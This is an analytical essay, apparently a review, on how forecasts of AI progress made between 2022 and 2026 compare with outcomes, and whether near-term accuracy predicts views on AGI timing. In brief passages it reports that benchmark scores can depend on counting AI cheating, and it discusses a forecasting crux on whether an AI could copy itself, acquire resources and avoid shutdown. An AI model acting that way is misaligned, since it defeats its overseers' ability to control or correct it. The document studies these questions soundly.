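AI researchers were much further off about new mathematics. The 2054 forecast mentioned earlier, for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, comes from AI Impacts' fourth survey. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts ran the surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the last one, it wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that about 10% replied and that AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 of the answers. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

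The researchers could have given a median of 2054 and still thought a solution by 2026 was possible. Suppose one researcher's probability of a solution rose in a straight line from zero in December 2024 to 50% in 2054. He would have given about a 3% chance of a solution by September 2026, for a log score of about 3.5. That is a bad score, but much better than he would have received for forecasting "never".

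The answers are also hard to reconcile. The same survey's median for HLMI was 2042. By definition, HLMI can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and solving famous mathematics problems is a task. The researchers therefore expected machines to do every task twelve years before they expected them to solve these problems. Different people may have answered the two questions, but a consistent group couldn't give both medians. (The median for the automation of every occupation was 2098, so the old gap between that date and HLMI also remained.) The 2054 date was probably never a carefully considered forecast.

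Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the LEAP experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. If the proof that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 stands, it favors the first group's forecast over the second's by 2.7 to 1. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) relays a claim that the work took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. The proof is therefore much stronger evidence that AI can solve such a problem than that it can do so more cheaply than people.

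The date of 2054 looks much too late even without that proof, which mathematicians haven't finished checking. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The mathematician Noga Alon called it "arguably the best known problem" in its branch of geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation" if a person had written it. A strict grader could still object that the conjecture isn't a Millennium Problem.

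### Which group did best?

In his October 2026 review, Todd concludes that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress the most. He finds that the general public also greatly underestimated it, experts underestimated it less, and company heads slightly overestimated it. The 2022 tournament supports part of this ranking, since its experts gave the AI results higher probabilities than its superforecasters did.

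But when nearly everyone's forecasts are too low, the people who give the highest numbers score best, whatever their reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute finds that LEAP's experts and superforecasters usually give similar forecasts, and that when they differ, the experts tend to predict more progress. Todd's ranking may therefore mostly measure optimism. If progress had stalled in 2025, the same forecasters might have ranked in the opposite order, as they did on climate technology.

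Company heads' forecasts are the hardest to compare with those of other groups. Panelists all answer the same questions, but company heads choose what to predict and when, and often give no probability. Todd's rule of allowing them up to three times as long is useful when reading their interviews, but it isn't a score that can be compared with the panel's.

Todd also graded his own LEAP forecasts. Three fell within the ranges he gave, and two were much too low. For example, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% a year earlier. He thinks he made two mistakes. After progress sped up in 2024, he assumed a pace between the old and new ones in case the change didn't last. He also measured progress in percentage points. He now says that at low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a test on which AI scores very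 low can be much closer to solved than it looks.

### Grading a year before it ends

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey despite predicting only $17 billion of revenue, so almost everybody must have missed that question badly. In January 2026 she published new forecasts in Planned Obsolescence, including five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five harder ones she put at about 20%. She graded them early, as of 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

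| Field | About 80% | In August | About 20% | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
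| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The last entry shows how a forecast's wording can make it hard to score. By then, AI had found computer-checked answers to more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra was ready to call the forecast beaten. Other people objected that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. Cotra had been thinking mainly about the mathematics, but she had written "write a paper", so she marked the forecast ambiguous and said it felt beaten "in spirit".

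Cotra's table doesn't really show that AI is reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, as she concludes. She gave five tasks an 80% chance of being done between mid-January and the end of December, and another five a 20% chance. If a task's chance of being done is the same each month until it happens, each 80% task had about a 62% chance of being done by 13 August, and each 20% task about 13%. Her forecast therefore implied that roughly three of the 80% tasks and fewer than one of the 20% tasks would be done by then. She counts two of the 80% tasks as clearly done and a third as probably done, and one of the 20% tasks as arguably done, which almost exactly matches her forecast.

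Her forecasts of quantities support her better. She predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined $110 billion in annualized revenue in December, and the first two had almost reached that by July. She also expected METR's longest time horizon to be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought this was clearly too low. The time horizon forecast may be hard to settle because METR's figure for a model can depend heavily on how it counts cheating.

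Cotra left much of the grading to two AI models, Fable and Sol, which disagreed about the birthday party. Her wording for one task also changed. In January she compared AI with a top player of *Slay the Spire 2*, but in August she quoted a version that compared it with a top player with 50 hours of practice. The August version is easier, though AI hasn't managed either one.

### Slow forecasts, and questions nobody asked

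Forecasters who expected little change have done well on the economy. Todd and most others thought that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. An overall verdict should count this success, but it is easy to overlook because organizers ask many more questions about tests. Of AI Digest's eleven questions, five were about test scores and four about OpenAI's risk ratings. Only two, on revenue and public concern, were about AI's place in the wider world. The median forecast was far too low for revenue and far too high for public concern.

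Forecasting organizers like tests because anyone can look up the result. Cotra acknowledges in a footnote that this skews her own list, since tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI. Companies can train a model on a task if a computer can mark the answers, which is harder for something like planning a wedding, where few people try to define success exactly. Test designers also prefer problems that current AI fails, so scores on a new test start low and have much more room to rise than to fall.

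Even within mathematics, a forecast's accuracy depends on which problems are counted. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) claims that AI can now solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time, based on its scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where the answers are already known to someone. The same paper lists 49 FrontierMath problems that nobody had solved when they were posed. By autumn 2026, AI had solved five of these alone and five more together with people. A forecast of "90% by 2026" would look accurate on the first set of problems but would be too high by 70 percentage points or more on the second.

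Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as believers expect, but more useful only as fast as skeptics expect. It thinks the 2025 survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. Better evidence about usefulness will take longer to arrive. LEAP's median expert, for instance, expects people with a year's experience or less to make up about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies until 2040, roughly the same as today and half the share in 2019. Nobody can grade that forecast for years, whereas scores on a new test can rise from near zero to nearly perfect in two years. Early judgments of who was right will therefore rest mostly on test scores.

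## Does accuracy on near-term questions show who is right about arrival?

The few direct checks found almost no link between forecasters' near-term accuracy and their long-run beliefs, and people who agree about next year's AI test scores can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. This matters because most of the evidence for judging believers and skeptics is how well they predicted test scores between 2022 and 2026. The value of that evidence depends largely on whether skill at predicting scores carries over to predicting AGI's arrival.

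There are good reasons to expect forecasters who are accurate on near-term questions to be somewhat more accurate about arrival. Many timelines start from near-term forecasts. The AI Futures Project, for instance, partly bases its dates on how fast AI is improving now, so if it has the current pace wrong, its dates will probably be wrong too. Habits such as checking base rates and revising forecasts in response to news should help with both near-term and long-term questions. Until AGI arrives, readers have no better test of a forecaster than her record on other questions about AI.

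How much a good record should count depends on how often skill at predicting test scores goes together with skill at predicting AGI's arrival. Suppose half of all AI forecasters are good at predicting test scores, and a good record identifies them perfectly. If 30% of them are also good at predicting AGI's arrival, compared with 20% of the other half, a good record raises the chance that a forecaster's AGI date deserves trust from 25% to 30%. If the figures are 45% and 5%, the chance rises from 25% to 45%.

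AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can check the percentages forecasters give for when it will. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone may be well calibrated on a short, clear question, such as whether an AI will score above 90% on MMLU by 2025, and badly calibrated on a long, vague one, such as when AI will reach human level. The MMLU forecaster can extend a trend line, but forecasting human-level AI requires guessing how several stages that nobody has seen will go.

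The same review contrasts AI researchers, who know the subject but aren't trained forecasters, with superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting but don't specialize in AI. It finds no evidence on how to weigh one kind of expertise against the other. (Language models drafted most of the review, and it repeats Armstrong and Sotala's faulty comparison of experts with non-experts, but the warning about calibration doesn't depend on that.)

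### What the tournament and the survey found

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested the inference most directly. For participants in its 2022 tournament, it compared accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with beliefs about threats to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more worried or less worried than the rest.

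This result is weaker than it sounds. The institute compared accuracy with beliefs about risk, not with dates for AGI, and many of the 38 questions were about hydrogen, carbon capture or weapons. Luck could also have hidden a real link. If luck accounted for 90% of the variation in participants' scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and belief would appear as only about 0.13. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero.

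More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favor the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1, if he hasn't. Even a question about AGI itself may therefore provide very little evidence about which group is right.

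The AI Digest survey at the end of 2024 provides a second check. Epoch AI split the respondents into those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher test scores. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the second group's slight lead could easily be due to chance.

However, that comparison included few real skeptics. Half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so about four in five of the "later" group expected it in the 2030s. The survey shows that people who gave a date such as 2029 were about as accurate on near-term questions as people who gave one such as 2035. People who expect HLMI in 2080 might have been more or less accurate than either group.

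### The same scores, different dates

Epoch AI argues that people who expect AGI later don't necessarily expect benchmark scores to rise more slowly, because they may think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards AGI. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI thinks a crucial reason for the gap between their dates is that they interpret benchmarks differently.

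The invented forecasters Ines and Tom could disagree in the same way. Suppose both think that today's tests cover 80% of what professionals do, and that AI will master that part by 2028. Ines expects the remaining 20% to take another eight years, so her median is 2036. Tom expects it to take another 48, so his median is 2076. If they also expect scores to rise at the same rate until 2028, their forecasts about those tests will match, and so will their grades. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about AI's uneven abilities. A system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the last 20%.

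RE-Bench, the set of machine learning problems in the AI Digest survey, leaves out parts of real AI research. Epoch AI describes the tasks as very "clean", with quick feedback and little happening in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A respondent could have predicted the RE-Bench score exactly whether they believed AI would do AI research by itself soon or not for thirty years.

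A test can still become informative if one side says in advance that AI will fail it. Tom might think that the last 20% consists of long projects with unclear goals, and expect AI to remain bad at them through 2030. If Ines expects AI to be good at them by then, they should both forecast how well AI will do on those projects, because their records on easier tests can't substitute for that forecast.

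### Forecasts that ran for decades

Other fields have had more time to check long-range forecasts, but have produced few results. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for past forecasts covering at least ten years, for his report *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* Many of those he found were too vague to score or lacked probabilities. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from them about how accurate people are over that long.

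Tetlock and colleagues had better data, because Tetlock had been collecting experts' probabilities since the 1980s. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy fell faster over time on the topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

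That is some support for trusting near-term records, since an advantage at short range was a sign that knowledge would keep helping at longer range. By analogy, the experts' better forecasts of AI test scores in the 2022 tournament might count slightly in favor of their AGI dates. But the analogy is loose, because Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely. Their forecasters could also look up how often countries had previously built nuclear weapons or changed their borders, while nobody has a base rate for AGI.

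### Searching for a crux

If general accuracy is weak evidence about arrival, believers and skeptics can look for a *crux*, a question with a near-term answer that would change what one or both of them believe about the larger dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such questions about AI risk after discussion alone had failed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views during the 2022 tournament, despite four months of debate.

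For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined this as human extinction, or a collapse in population or output lasting at least a million years. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by members of the effective altruism community. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

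The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

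*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' full account of this "adversarial collaboration", explains how they ranked possible cruxes. They used three probabilities from each participant: the chance that the answer to a question would be yes, the chance of catastrophe if it was, and the chance of catastrophe if it wasn't. From these they calculated how far the answer should move that person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe on average, and how far it should narrow or widen the gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant.

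One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics said a real demonstration would move them more than theoretical arguments had. Concerned participants would worry less if several more years of progress didn't produce those abilities. Yet the answer should narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by only roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

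The two groups' best questions were mostly different. The concerned group's were about whether researchers could make AI systems do what people intend, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030, perhaps because that would mean something surprising had happened. The economic effects of AI in the next few years and progress in many of its abilities didn't seem to be strong cruxes, although most forecasting contests ask about them.

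The 5% narrowing was in disagreement about catastrophe, and it may not apply to disagreement about arrival dates. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The skeptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. A similar project about AGI dates might find better cruxes, because progress by 2030 bears more directly on when AGI will arrive than on whether it will kill everyone.

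Opponents in other fields don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. They were describing their own changes of mind, which is an easier standard to meet than a shift in probabilities recorded before and after the collaboration.

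### How one answer moves two people

Suppose Ines and Tom agree to forecast whether AI agents will complete at least half of 200 randomly chosen, month-long office projects without human help by the end of 2028. They write down their answers and how each result would change their forecasts of AGI by the end of 2040.

| | Ines | Tom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 60% | 20% | |
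| AGI by 2040, before the answer | 65% | 20% | 45 points |
| AGI by 2040, if the answer is yes | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| AGI by 2040, if the answer is no | 50% | 10% | 40 points |

Each person's two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability they gave each answer, must average to their original forecast. For Ines, 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 50% = 65%, and for Tom, 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. If the answer is yes, Tom moves up by 40 points and Ines by only 10, because she already expected a yes. If the answer is no, Ines moves down by 15 points and Tom by 10.

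The gap should shrink from 45 points to an average of 25 by Ines's probabilities, or 35 by Tom's. Either figure would make this a far better crux than any the institute reported.

It works because Ines and Tom disagree about the answer. Suppose instead that they both gave "yes" a 20% chance, and that Ines would still go up to 75% if it happened. To keep her average at 65%, she would have to fall to 62.5% if it didn't. The gap between them would be 15 points after a yes and 52.5 after a no, which averages to 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 52.5 = 45 points, the same as before. When two people agree on the chance of each answer, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer on average.

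That also helps explain why test scores make poor cruxes for people like Lifland and Erdil. If both assign about the same probability to each score, they can't expect the result to bring their forecasts much closer together, though it may change both their dates. The institute similarly explains its own weak results by noting that if one question could settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

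Tom's 60% is the most valuable number in the table because, if he hadn't written it down, he could see AI complete the projects and then decide that office work had never been a good test of general intelligence.

### Better AI and a transformed world

A forecaster could predict perfectly what AI can do and still be wrong about what happens to the economy. Hanania finds the missing growth and job losses more puzzling because AI has improved so rapidly. Readers who trust a forecaster about jobs because she was right about test scores are making a second inference of the same kind as the first. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows how this inference can fail, since AI got better at reading scans but hospitals still needed radiologists.

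Sarma and colleagues describe a group they call economic skeptics, who may expect AGI soon but not a transformed economy until the 2040s or later. Regulation, liability, the slow work of reorganizing companies and a shortage of robots could cause the delay. People who expect faster change reply that a sufficiently capable AI could solve many of these problems itself.

Forecasters can separate these views by answering questions about both abilities and effects. The table gives example questions for the end of 2030, with invented thresholds, and the answers that three views would suggest.

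| By the end of 2030 | AI and the economy both change fast | AI improves fast, the economy slowly | AI stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents complete most month-long office projects without help | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI agents run a research project for six months and produce work that independent experts accept | Yes | Yes | No |
| People with a year's experience or less make up under 3% of new hires at the largest technology companies | Yes | Perhaps | No |
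| US output per person grows by at least 5% in each of two consecutive years, measured from its previous peak | Yes | No | No |
| Labor force participation in rich countries falls at least 5 points below its 2025 level | Yes | No | No |

The first two questions can't separate the first view from the second, even if a contest adds more tests like them. The last two can't separate the second view from the third, so someone who believed in rapid AI progress and a slow economy would score the same on them as someone who thought AI progress had stalled. Hiring could also fall because of a recession, and participation because the population is aging. It would therefore help if forecasters recorded what they would expect if AI made no further progress.

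Epoch AI recorded a conversation in which Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett compared their expected dates for such effects, including sustained economic growth of at least 5% a year. Their timelines for the main milestones differed by a factor of two or three. If one person expects such growth in ten years and another in thirty, its absence in 2030 will be little evidence for either forecast, so questions about the economy need dates in 2035 and 2040 as well.

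Sarma and colleagues doubt that economic data will settle the matter gradually. Electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity, because companies first had to reorganize around it. Flat growth in 2030 could mean that AI isn't very useful, or that companies are still reorganizing. Asking people whether AI helps them isn't reliable either. In a randomized trial by METR in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a lot since then, but a forecast about AI's usefulness should still specify something measurable, such as how long the work takes.
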